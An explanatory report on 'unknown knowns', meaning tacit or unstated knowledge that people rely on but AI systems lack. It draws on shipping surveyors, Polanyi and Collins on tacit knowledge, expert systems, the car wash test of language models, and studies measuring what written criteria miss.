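# Unknown knowns: why AI systems miss tacit and contextual knowledge that people hold

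## What is an "unknown known"?

An unknown known is something that people know and rely on but that the machine they work with lacks, often because nobody has stated it. The phrase plays on a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US Secretary of Defense, and software researchers, economists and a philosopher have each defined it differently. It matters for artificial intelligence because a computer system works from what people have written, recorded or typed in, while people draw on much more.

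A case from shipping shows how ordinary such knowledge can be. DNV, a company that inspects ships and certifies them for international waters, employs about 1,000 surveyors, who work through checklists and know most of them by heart. The old checklists marked newly added items in red. When DNV moved to a new digital system, the red marking disappeared, and surveyors had to search through layers of menus for the new items. *Knowns and Unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023) reports that the surveyors blamed developers who did not understand surveying. That is one side's account, but it is easy to believe. Only the changes are new to someone who already knows a list, but a developer who has never worked from it may well take the red marking for decoration.

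Asking users does not always solve this. When DNV was replacing its whole survey system, it held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and ran tests with them every two or three months. The developers still did not know that surveyors use the software to build a good relationship with a ship's captain. The surveyor and captain plan the day together using drawings and checklists, often on the surveyor's screen, and a friendly captain will have hatches opened and maintenance work stopped. The surveyors had not mentioned this because they considered it informal and of no interest to developers. Sporsem and colleagues learned of it by following seven surveyors for more than 80 hours in total. Their study was small and covered only one company, which also funded it, but surveyors and managers broadly confirmed the findings at a workshop.

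### Rumsfeld's three categories and the missing fourth

At a Pentagon press briefing in February 2002, a journalist told Rumsfeld that reports suggested no direct link between Saddam Hussein's regime in Iraq and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied by sorting knowledge into three kinds, which he later explained with examples in his memoir, *Known and Unknown*. Known knowns are facts people are sure of, such as the fact that gravity makes objects fall. Known unknowns are gaps that people know about, such as the exact extent of Iran's nuclear program, and may be able to fill by asking the right questions. Unknown unknowns are gaps that nobody knows exist, and his example was the hijackings of September 11, 2001. He had heard a version of the idea in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on missile threats. Some members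 worried that intelligence briefers were treating a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it had not happened.

Rumsfeld named three of the four combinations of "known" and "unknown", leaving out the unknown known. Its meaning depends on who has the knowledge and who is unaware of it. In Rumsfeld's scheme both are the same "we", so an unknown known is something we do not know that we know. The philosopher Žižek read it this way in *What Donald Rumsfeld Doesn't Know That He Knows About Torture* (2004) and applied it to disavowed beliefs, meaning those a society pretends not to have although they underlie its public values.

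In requirements engineering, the branch of software work that finds out what a new system has to do, an unknown known is something the customer knows but the analyst interviewing them does not. Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues defined it as knowledge "that a customer holds but which they withhold from the analyst". The withholding is occasionally deliberate. The panel summary *Unknown knowns* (2011) includes people who keep quiet for their own advantage, but also people who do not realize that their knowledge is valuable, who try to express it and fail, or who do not realize that they have it.

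The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use the phrase differently again in *Prediction Machines* (2018), their book on the economics of AI. For them, an unknown known is a case where a machine has plenty of data and predicts confidently, but the "answer can be very wrong" (quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, 2019) because the data has a gap that nobody has noticed.

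In this report, an unknown known is knowledge that people hold and use but that a machine lacks. This is Gervasi's meaning, with a machine in place of the analyst. The economists' meaning, a confident wrong prediction, is one possible effect of this gap, and a likely one if the data omit a fact that everyone in a trade knows. But a machine may also be confidently wrong about something that no human knows, and it may be suitably unsure when it lacks a fact that people know.

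### Four places where knowledge drops out

A person's knowledge can be missing from a machine's answer for four reasons. The person may be unable to put it into words. They may be able to but not do so. Someone may have said it or written it down where the machine has no access to it. Or the machine may have it but not use it.

None of the work cited above uses exactly this classification, but Gervasi and colleagues come close. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) sets out Gervasi and colleagues' framework in logical notation. The framework classifies each piece of information by whether it is relevant to the project, whether the customer can express it, whether the customer did express it, and whether the analyst can access it. Access includes being able to reason and act on the information. But for machines, it is useful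 to treat having a fact and acting on it separately, as the car wash example below shows.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. For example, a parent can often tell from the way a child says "fine" that the day at school went badly, but would struggle to explain how. (Requirements engineers often use the term more broadly, for anything a customer fails to pass on.) One DNV surveyor decided within minutes of boarding a ship to check all the lamps certified for explosive atmospheres, and then found numerous other problems. Asked why he had started with the lamps, he mentioned experience and some things he had noticed on the way in, and then said, "I get this gut feeling." Sporsem and colleagues could name some of the clues that surveyors pick up, such as fresh paint, an untidy deck or a tense crew, but a list of clues does not tell a newcomer how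 to weigh them.

Asking experts more questions will not help much here. Ferrari and colleagues interviewed an art historian who said he attributed paintings by the "connoisseurship method", which named the skill but did not tell the analyst how to do it. The remedy is to watch the expert at work, or to train a machine on many examples of expert decisions. AI systems have certainly acquired some tacit knowledge already, since understanding ordinary language depends on it, as *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out.

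**People leave out some knowledge that they could state.** Someone who asks a neighbor to feed the cat may forget to say that the back door has to stay shut. People leave out such context because they assume the other person shares it, or because it doesn't seem relevant. The same art historian knew that many of the pictures he needed existed only on paper, in photo archives, but did not think this mattered for the software he wanted. The analyst found this out by asking whether the files were .jpg or .tiff.

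So a question is enough here, if somebody thinks to ask it. Ferrari and colleagues suggest that confusion is a good guide to what to ask. In 34 practice interviews, they collected 232 remarks that the analyst had found ambiguous. Nearly all of these led to information that had been missing from the conversation. Only 9% revealed nothing new when the customers were computer scientists, and 4% when they were experts in other fields. The researchers classified the remarks themselves and warn against generalizing from the figures. Their method also misses remarks that the analyst misreads without noticing, because a wrong reading that seems sensible causes no confusion to prompt a question.

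### What a language model has to go on

Knowledge can also be lost after somebody has stated it. How this happens depends on where an AI system gets its information. A language model is an AI system that learns to continue text. It contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the developers' software has the model assign probabilities to the next word or piece of a word in a text, compares these with what actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real continuation more probable. After this has been repeated across an enormous quantity of text, the parameters reflect much of what the text contained, from grammar to facts about car washes. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions. The parameters then normally stay fixed while people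 use the model.

Not everything people know gets into the training text. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) lists conversations, emails, drafts, meeting notes and code changes among the material that does. But researchers tend not to publish failed experiments, and programmers tend not to document how they tracked down bugs, because writing these things up takes more effort than it seems to be worth. The knowledge that a model's parameters do absorb is also hard to inspect. Researchers can draw facts out of a model with fill-in-the-blank sentences, but nobody can look up and correct a single item as they would in a written document, a contrast that *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) emphasizes.

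A model answers a question using its parameters and its context, which is the text it is given. The context includes instructions from the company that runs the service, the conversation so far, any documents the user has attached, and results from searches or other tools. Products that remember earlier conversations typically save notes and add them to the context. If a fact is in neither the parameters nor the context, the model can only work it out or guess.

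**Some knowledge exists but is out of the machine's reach.** Suppose a family has written a child's nut allergy on a card on the fridge, then asks an AI assistant to order the birthday cake. The assistant cannot see the card. DNV had a similar problem after it added a chat function to its software to keep surveyors' discussions of hard problems on file for their colleagues. The surveyors used the chat for simple questions but phoned each other about difficult ones, because calls led to fewer misunderstandings. The most useful conversations therefore left no record. Context that AI tools cannot access cannot affect their results (*Correctness, confidence, and context*, 2026). The remedy is to connect the machine to the files or have somebody type the information in. A better model may think to ask about allergies, but it still cannot read the card. Access can also be unwelcome, since people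 sometimes choose the phone because a call is private.

An unknown known can be knowledge that the machine has but does not use. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News, many about whether language models can infer what people take for granted. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models, in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

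The other 48 presumably had some information about where a car needs to be when someone washes it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, using 1,145 questions that describe an impossible task, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, but include numbers that prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined the task 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. Some models noticed the problem and carried on regardless. When the researchers asked about such cases again without the misleading task, the models could often supply the missing common sense. The percentages do not show how often this happens in daily use, because the researchers selected questions that make models fail.

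Li and colleagues point out that a right answer does not prove that the model used the knowledge either. A model that favors driving in general will pass the car wash question. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, much as if the user were going to the car wash to buy a gift card. All ten models they tested applied a requirement that was not there more often than they missed one that was. On a scale from 0 (the answer never tracks the requirement) to 1 (it always does), the models scored between 0.41 and 0.88, with the best about level with human raters, who scored 0.87. Models still frequently missed one type of requirement, the car wash type, where some object has to be at the destination.

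The model already has the information it needs, so the remedy is to change how it handles the question, but such changes have proved fragile. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 with a short structured prompt, but between 0% and 30% of the time when the same prompt was placed inside longer sets of working instructions. Li and colleagues ran twelve prompting comparisons on their paired questions, and only one showed an improvement. Stronger models have come out since these tests and may make the mistake less often.

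These failures can all look the same to someone who sees only the result. If the birthday cake arrives with nuts in it, the parents may never have mentioned the allergy, or it may have been posted on the fridge, or it may have been in the assistant's instructions. The obvious first step is to check the instructions. If the allergy is there, telling the assistant again may not be enough, and someone should check the order before it goes out.

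## Why do people know more than they can say?

The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge". His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell", and its first example is recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers, but they usually cannot explain how.

A witness can help the police reconstruct a face without being able to say how she recognizes it. With an Identikit, she picks a nose, a mouth and a hairline from a stock of drawings until the picture resembles the suspect. This looks like a counterexample to Polanyi's view, but *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his reply that she has to compare each drawing with the face she remembers, and she cannot say how she makes the comparison. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962)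 describes how Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognized him only when he saw a film of him walking about.

Polanyi argued that people know more than they can say because they rely on details without paying attention to them. Someone who sees that a friend is annoyed attends to the annoyance, not to the small movements of the friend's face that reveal it. A blind man exploring a room with a stick feels objects at the tip of the stick, not jerks against his palm. Paying attention to the details tends to spoil the performance. A batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball, and the word "table" stops meaning anything to someone who repeats it twenty times while concentrating on their lips and tongue. So people cannot easily observe the details while using them, and may never have noticed them.

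Psychologists had found something similar. In one experiment that Polanyi cites, Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed volunteers a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The volunteers soon expected a shock when they saw those syllables, but when the experimenters asked them to identify the syllables, they named the wrong ones.

The details need not stay hidden. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscle movements in a skill, and he gave a formula for keeping a bicycle upright. A rider who tilts by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r that depends on the speed v:

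r ∝ v²/α

A cyclist who doubles their speed while leaning at the same angle has to follow a curve four times as wide. Cyclists do this without having heard of the formula, and a beginner who learned it would still have to learn to coordinate the movements to stay upright. Similarly, a medical student can memorize the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still need practice with patients to recognize it. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is ultimately tacit in structure, because even a plain statement is useless to someone who does not understand how it relates to experience.

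His explanation is about what a person can attend to and report. It leaves open whether an observer or a camera could pick up the details the person misses.

### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covers three different things, which he calls relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

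Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. The person who has it may be keeping it secret, or may not realize that someone else needs to hear it. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser, and found that nobody succeeded using written sources alone. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give one reason. The laser had a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood this heavy object on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its design and mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. A short lead has low inductance, so it does little to hold back a sudden pulse of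 current. Many people built working lasers this way before anyone explained to them why the lead mattered.

Once somebody has worked out why the short lead matters, one sentence is enough to make this knowledge explicit. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's book, objects that scientists who copied the short lead without knowing that it mattered had no knowledge of it. That seems right for those scientists, who had a habit that happened to work. But whether or not they had knowledge, the documents leave out the length of the lead, so a newcomer who has only the documents can't learn it from them. Most other relational knowledge is unstated context that a visit or a good question will bring out.

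Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, for which a formula exists that nobody can work out fast enough to stay upright. Collins (2007), in *Bicycling on the Moon*, imagines riding where a bicycle would fall over more slowly, giving the rider more time to calculate. For Collins, scientists make somatic knowledge explicit when they explain how the skill works or build a machine that has it, and a robot with fast enough reactions might well ride by the formula.

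The same critique applies here too, because a skilled typist who cannot say where the keys are has knowledge that is no less tacit just because a typing machine exists. This is hard to dispute as a point about the typist. But someone deciding whether to buy the machine needs to know whether it can type, which Collins's test can show.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and individuals pick it up by living in it. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes collective knowledge as well as balance, because a cyclist has to know what drivers in that city expect and will tolerate. Collins also analyzed the work of a master baker and found that machines can take over much of it, but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, which depends on what people want from bread. Making this kind of knowledge explicit would require a scientific explanation of social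 life. Collins does not see one coming "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that some genius may find one tomorrow.

Most skills mix the three, which feel much the same to a learner. This is one reason it took Collins decades to separate them.

### Machines built from written rules

For much of the history of AI, programmers tried to get knowledge into machines by writing it down. In the 1980s the leading method was the expert system. Engineers interviewed specialists, turned their answers into rules such as "if these conditions hold, then conclude this", and had a computer apply them. Some of these systems worked well. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend treatment for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation by Victor Yu and colleagues, outside specialists rated its advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's doctors.

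Interviewing the specialists was the hard part. Some gave the rules they had learned as students but departed from them in practice. Others, like the art historian with his "connoisseurship method", named the skill without describing it. Each exception needed a new rule, which could clash with the old ones. Expert systems succeeded in narrow fields but not as a general way to build AI. Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that these systems captured only the shallowest and most regular layer of what experts know.

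In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a program knows that a cup is on the table, the lamp is on and the door is open, and that a robot then moves the cup to a shelf. The program has a rule for working out where the cup is now, but none for concluding that the lamp is still on. People never state such simple facts because nobody needs to be told them, but a program can't derive them by logic alone. A program with 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts to track could need close to 100,000 statements like "moving the cup does not switch off the lamp".

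Logicians later found much shorter ways to do this. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to list the actions that change each fact, so that the program can treat the fact as unchanged after any other action. That solves most of the logical difficulty if the lists are complete. But if the cup was holding down some papers next to an open window, moving it can let them blow away. Somebody has to think of that beforehand, or the program needs a way to determine that the window matters and the lamp does not. This wider version of the frame problem is the one that has interested philosophers.

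Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), as Chuma and colleagues summarize it, he argued that AI built from symbols and rules would fail because skilled performance depends on having a body and being in a situation. On this view, a few things in the room already stand out to the person with the cup, so she doesn't have to start with a thousand separate facts and discard the irrelevant ones. The frame problem arises only for a system that has to start from the facts. Dreyfus was largely right about rules. He later doubted neural networks too, but for a different reason. He thought a network might have to be very similar to a human being to generalize from examples as people do.

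Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s, was the most determined attempt to write down what people know. His staff entered common-sense facts by hand, such as that people stop buying things once they are dead. After 40 years the database had 25 million entries. The computer scientist Peter Denning concludes that even this was not enough to make machines into experts, and that Cyc confirmed how much of an expert's knowledge people cannot state as propositions (quoted in the publisher's announcement of his book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*). His conclusion goes further than the evidence, because people can easily state a great deal of common sense, including the facts Lenat's staff entered. Cyc may have fallen short because there are too many such facts, or because a program cannot identify which ones apply, rather than because people cannot put them into words.

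Economists met the same obstacle when they asked which jobs computers would take. David Autor of MIT named it "Polanyi's paradox" in a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. To automate a task with conventional software, a programmer has to spell out the steps. Programmers can do this for bookkeeping and repetitive factory work, but not for cleaning a hotel room or persuading a jury, so some of the tasks people find easiest are among the hardest to program. Autor used this to explain why computers had displaced many middle-wage office and factory jobs while employment grew in both well-paid professions and low-paid services.

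Autor described two ways to automate work that depends on knowledge people can't put into words. A company can simplify the machine's surroundings so that it needs less knowledge, as warehouses do when they lay out their floors for robots. Or engineers can have the machine learn the rules from examples. In 2014 he found that this second method gave uneven results. Developers now use it to build nearly all leading AI systems, and it has reopened the argument about what machines can know.

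### Today's dispute

In *Turing's Mistake*, Denning (2027) argues that machines will not acquire tacit knowledge. He lists five areas that they miss: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. He calls the obstacle the representation problem, because a computer can work only on data and instructions in a physical form it can process. Tacit knowledge is hard to put into such a form, and people do not even know how they hold it. A virtuoso violinist cannot tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music, so Denning argues that nobody can tell a machine how to do it either.

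Cheng agrees that people cannot write such knowledge down but argues that machines can still learn it. His example is Cook Ding, the butcher in an ancient Chinese parable. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment earlier, which depended on the angle of his wrist. Cheng calls such variables "continuously coupled" and argues that no set of separate if-then rules, however long, can capture them. Apprentices learn by practice instead. Cheng argues that language models do too, by adjusting a vast number of interacting parameters, and that so do robots that learn by trial and error or by imitation.

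Coupling is a good reason to expect rulebooks to fail, but it does not make knowledge impossible to write down. Equations routinely describe variables that depend on one another, as Polanyi's bicycle formula does for tilt, speed and steering. Cheng also offers a proof that nobody can fully explain a language model in readable rules, because such rules would amount to an expert system, and expert systems are weaker than language models. But the weakness of the expert systems people have built so far does not rule out a better one.

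Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks for tacit knowledge in a model's internal mechanisms. She uses a definition by the philosopher Martin Davies, which requires more than behaving as though one followed a rule but less than containing the rule in written form, as Cyc does. Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something. A single internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that share a meaning, such as every question about the Eiffel Tower's location. Those inputs must also have a property in common that sends them to that mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks failed this last condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes the condition, arguing that a language model's representations of inputs with similar meanings are close enough together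 to satisfy it.

Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who altered some of the parameters of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's answers to rephrased questions mostly changed as well, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. If it had memorized each sentence separately, only the targeted sentence should have changed. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to change related answers or changed unrelated ones. Other researchers also later found that editing different parts of the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether Meng's team had located the fact.

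The location of the Eiffel Tower is tacit knowledge in Davies's sense because an engineer cannot simply read it off the machine. Budding's argument suggests that a machine can hold such knowledge and use it fairly consistently, although nobody entered it as a rule. But anyone can say where the tower is, so this knowledge is not tacit in Polanyi's sense, and the argument does not show that a model knows what a violinist knows.

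Collins and his co-author, the computer scientist Simon Thorne, make a narrower complaint than Denning's. Theirs is about where models get their information. In a 2014 study, Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who argued that the standard detectors could not work. They found the paper professionally written but decided to ignore it, because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the two cited each other too much, and it read like a typical attack on relativity. According to Collins and Thorne, physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking in small, closed groups that language models are not part of.

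A model with a search tool can check some of these reasons without being present, for example by looking up an author's publications and counting the citations. But it cannot look up how much each reason should count. Collins and Thorne admit that they could not say where to draw the line on self-citation either, and that their own paper, which cites Collins a great deal, might cross it. They also accept that a model might arrive at similar judgments from written text alone. But they worry that a model that goes by what is common in the literature would dismiss every radical idea, whereas the physicists knew they risked missing "an unknown Einstein".

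*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) tested models' insider knowledge by asking several of them to write up an invented discovery by the LIGO observatory, in which a black hole of 1,000 solar masses was merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two pointed out that neutron stars cannot be much heavier than 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that the signal's frequency would have been too low for LIGO to detect. Physicists have published both limits, so the test is weaker evidence of missing insider knowledge than it looks. The models had probably been trained on the information but failed to use it, as in the car wash example, and the instruction to write a paper did not encourage them to object.

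Collins and Thorne go further and argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing more down or correct the models by hand. That may explain why a model suddenly solves a puzzle that people have been discussing online, but it does not explain new mathematics. Chuma and colleagues cite AlphaProof Nexus, a system that uses language models to write proofs and a program to check them. It proved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for which there was no human solution to absorb. Mathematics is an unusually favorable case, however, because a program can immediately check whether an attempt has worked, and nobody has such a program for judging whether a strange paper is worth reading.

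Collins and Thorne say that their claims about access describe only the present. Models can now process speech, and one could in principle be given a research group's conversations. Collins and Thorne think it would still lack the researchers' general training in physics, and that feeding uncontrolled talk into models would be dangerous. These are reasons to keep a model out or train it differently, but they do not show that it could never learn.

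### From "cannot be written" to "cannot be learned"

Denning's argument depends on what it means to encode knowledge. One can encode either a description of how to do something or a record of somebody doing it. A photograph of a face with a name attached is a record, and whoever took it did not have to explain how to recognize the person. Chuma and colleagues describe a webcam system, made by a company where two of them work, that identifies up to 30 people at once by turning each face into a list of numbers that nobody can interpret. Recognizing a face is Polanyi's own first example of knowing more than we can say, and the people who built the system did not have to put that knowledge into words.

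Denning accepts much of this. He says that machines can often store descriptions of skillful *outcomes*, and learning systems train on examples of outcomes. He also says that neural networks will form a "machine tacit knowledge" that people cannot understand. AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go from expert games and from playing against itself, is an example. It judged positions well enough to beat the best players, but neither the system nor its makers could state the basis of those judgments as rules. If machines can hold knowledge that no one has written down, then people's inability to write down their own does not prevent machines from acquiring something that does the same job.

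Denning's remaining claim is that the machine's version will differ from the human one, and in some ways it surely will. He says a robot violinist would not know how it feels to play beautifully or to listen. That may be true, but a robot without the feeling might still play well. Lacking the feeling would limit its playing only if the feeling guides a violinist's choices in a way that recordings of those choices do not reveal.

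The dispute is over whether a machine can acquire only what somebody has first stated. If it can acquire more, Denning's conclusion does not follow, and the question becomes whether the available examples contain enough of what people rely on. The answer probably differs among Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. Sensors can record a cyclist's movements in great detail, including those the cyclist never notices. Recordings of city traffic contain many of the local customs, though customs change after the recording. Even relational knowledge, which looks easiest to acquire, can be missed completely. The physicists' private conversations may never be recorded, and a machine could have studied every circuit diagram of the TEA laser without learning that the lead had to be short, because circuit diagrams do not show wire length.

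## Can machines learn what people cannot put into words?

Monumental, a Dutch company that builds bricklaying robots, started by interviewing bricklayers, but they often answered only that they had always done it that way. The company then studied hours of video and noticed that bricklayers vibrate their hand slightly as they press a brick into the mortar. The movement pushes mortar into the pores of the brick and makes a stronger bond, so Monumental designed its robots to do the same. The La Nación newspaper column *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana* points out that looking at thousands of finished walls would not have revealed the best way to build one.

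Here engineers spotted the movement and built it into the robot. Machine learning can skip that step. Developers give a system many examples of a situation and what a person did in it, such as X-ray images with a radiologist's diagnoses. Much as with a language model, training then adjusts the system's parameters to make the right diagnosis more likely, without the radiologist having to explain what she looks for.

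This works only if the recorded examples show both what the expert did and what she was responding to. A system trained on DNV's completed checklists would have the surveyors' findings, but not the fresh paint or the tense crew that led them to look where they did. Even with a good record, the system may learn something other than what the expert knows. If a hospital uses one scanner for its sickest patients, a system can do well by recognizing the scanner.

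### How much do written criteria leave out?

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Alexander Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's taste is missing from written criteria. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humor. People had already judged these texts 317 million times, by upvoting a joke, accepting a paper for a conference or putting a news story on a homepage. The researchers turned the judgments into 42 tasks, each of which was to predict one kind of judgment from the text.

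The study compared three models. The program model has only the results of checks that a computer can run, such as whether a change to some code makes a failing test pass. The criteria model also has a language model's scores for the text on written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud. The full model also has the text itself. It learns directly from people's choices, so it can pick up features that nobody has named.

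Take one text at random that people preferred and one that they did not. A model's score, known as its AUC, is the probability that it ranks the preferred text higher, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The "articulability gap" is what the full model adds to the criteria model:

articulability gap = AUC(full) − AUC(criteria)

The "verifiability gap" is what the criteria model adds to the program model. To compare tasks, the researchers also work out how much of the full model's advantage over guessing the criteria model achieves:

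articulated share = (AUC(criteria) − 0.5) / (AUC(full) − 0.5)

In predicting votes on short stories on Reddit, the criteria model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792, a gap of 0.127. The scores are 0.165 and 0.292 above 0.5, so the articulated share is 0.165 divided by 0.292, or 57%. The criteria did not capture the other 43% of what the full model could predict.

A gap like this might only mean that the researchers had overlooked some good criteria. They used four automated methods to find them, in which language models look at examples and propose what the preferred texts have in common. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score for stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and by their estimate an endless list would reach only 0.668. To put a limit on what they had missed, they borrowed a method from ecology. An ecologist who keeps catching species she has already recorded can conclude that few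 remain. Similarly, if the last search for criteria improved the score by G, and a fraction μ of its proposals were new, the criteria still missing should add at most about

G × μ / (1 − μ)

If the last gain were 0.004 and a fifth of the proposals were new, at most 0.001 of further gain would remain. This assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first, so one rare but powerful criterion could make the estimate too low.

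The full model might also have learned things that predict votes but have nothing to do with quality, such as the time of day when someone posted the story. The researchers searched for such features and corrected for them, which lowered the full model's score for stories by about 0.05. Roughly a third of the predictable preference still fell outside the written criteria.

In every field, the written criteria missed part of what the full model could predict. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, they generally accounted for at least 85% of it, although the missing part reached 26% for one mathematics task and 28% for one coding task. In fiction and academic peer review, 34–39% was missing. Programs alone did much worse. Checking whether a mathematical answer was correct hardly helped predict which answer the person asking would accept, while criteria such as a brief, clear argument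 helped somewhat.

The researchers had expected humor to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but criteria accounted for about 85% of the predictable preference in votes on Reddit jokes. One of the best criteria was whether people would share the joke, which hardly explains what makes it funny. This criterion works because the language model scoring the jokes can already judge fairly well what people share. A reader without that background could not apply it. The criteria therefore rely on some unstated knowledge in the model, so the measured gaps probably understate how much people leave unsaid.

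The gap between people's predictable preferences and what written criteria could explain was generally larger when more people took part in the judgment. In fiction, written criteria accounted for all of the predictable preference in experts' best-of lists, but only 57% of it in crowd votes. For academic papers, the share explained fell from 64% for prizes to 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Across 28 tasks, the number of judges had a moderate correlation of 0.46 with the size of the gap. Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which people pick up by living in a group. Another possibility is that voters have many different tastes, each easy to describe, and no single set of criteria fits them all. The researchers tried separate criteria for different subfields in eight tasks, and the gaps remained. But they had individual judges'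 decisions only for peer review, so they could not fully distinguish a shared taste from a mixture of tastes.

The researchers are careful not to call the gap tacit knowledge. They identified it by ruling out other explanations, and no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, so a good editor might have closed some of the gap by writing them by hand. Two people who read texts that only the full model rated highly described many of them as clear, surprising or new. So words for these qualities exist, but it is hard to spell out what makes a story surprising in enough detail for a machine to check.

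The study gives good evidence that a machine can learn, from examples, preferences that a long list of criteria fails to capture. The full model was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. No one knows how much of human taste the full model misses, because some of what it fails to predict is noise.

### What happens when developers train on the criteria

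Developers increasingly use written criteria to train language models. One model answers a question, another marks the answer against a rubric, and training makes answers with high marks more likely. This is much cheaper than asking people to judge every answer. But if the rubric omits something people value, including it in an answer doesn't raise the mark, and training will remove it whenever it conflicts with something that does.

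In a simple test, Spangher and colleagues had language models write many responses to the same prompt, then ranked the responses with both the criteria model and the full model. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model's top-ranked response was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, with top marks for escalation and payoff and zero for voice. The full model's was a first-person account with no dialogue, which had zero for escalation and payoff and top marks for voice. On average, the full model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile in the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's was at only about the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking. Choosing by the criteria therefore lost more of the unstated qualities than choosing by the full model lost of the stated ones.

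The difference is not large, and the researchers did not ask readers which stories they preferred or train a model on the criteria to see what it would lose. Their results on texts that people had already judged are stronger. When the two models disagreed about which of several papers would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria model. When they disagreed about votes on stories, it was right 1.5 times as often.

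More rules do not always help people either. Spangher and colleagues cite research by their colleague Daniel Ho in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

### Can models recognize a good research idea?

Experienced researchers can often sense which projects are worth doing, an ability they call taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models share it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

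Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with 60%. Nearly all the others did about as well as chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of how well models carry out tasks on their own.

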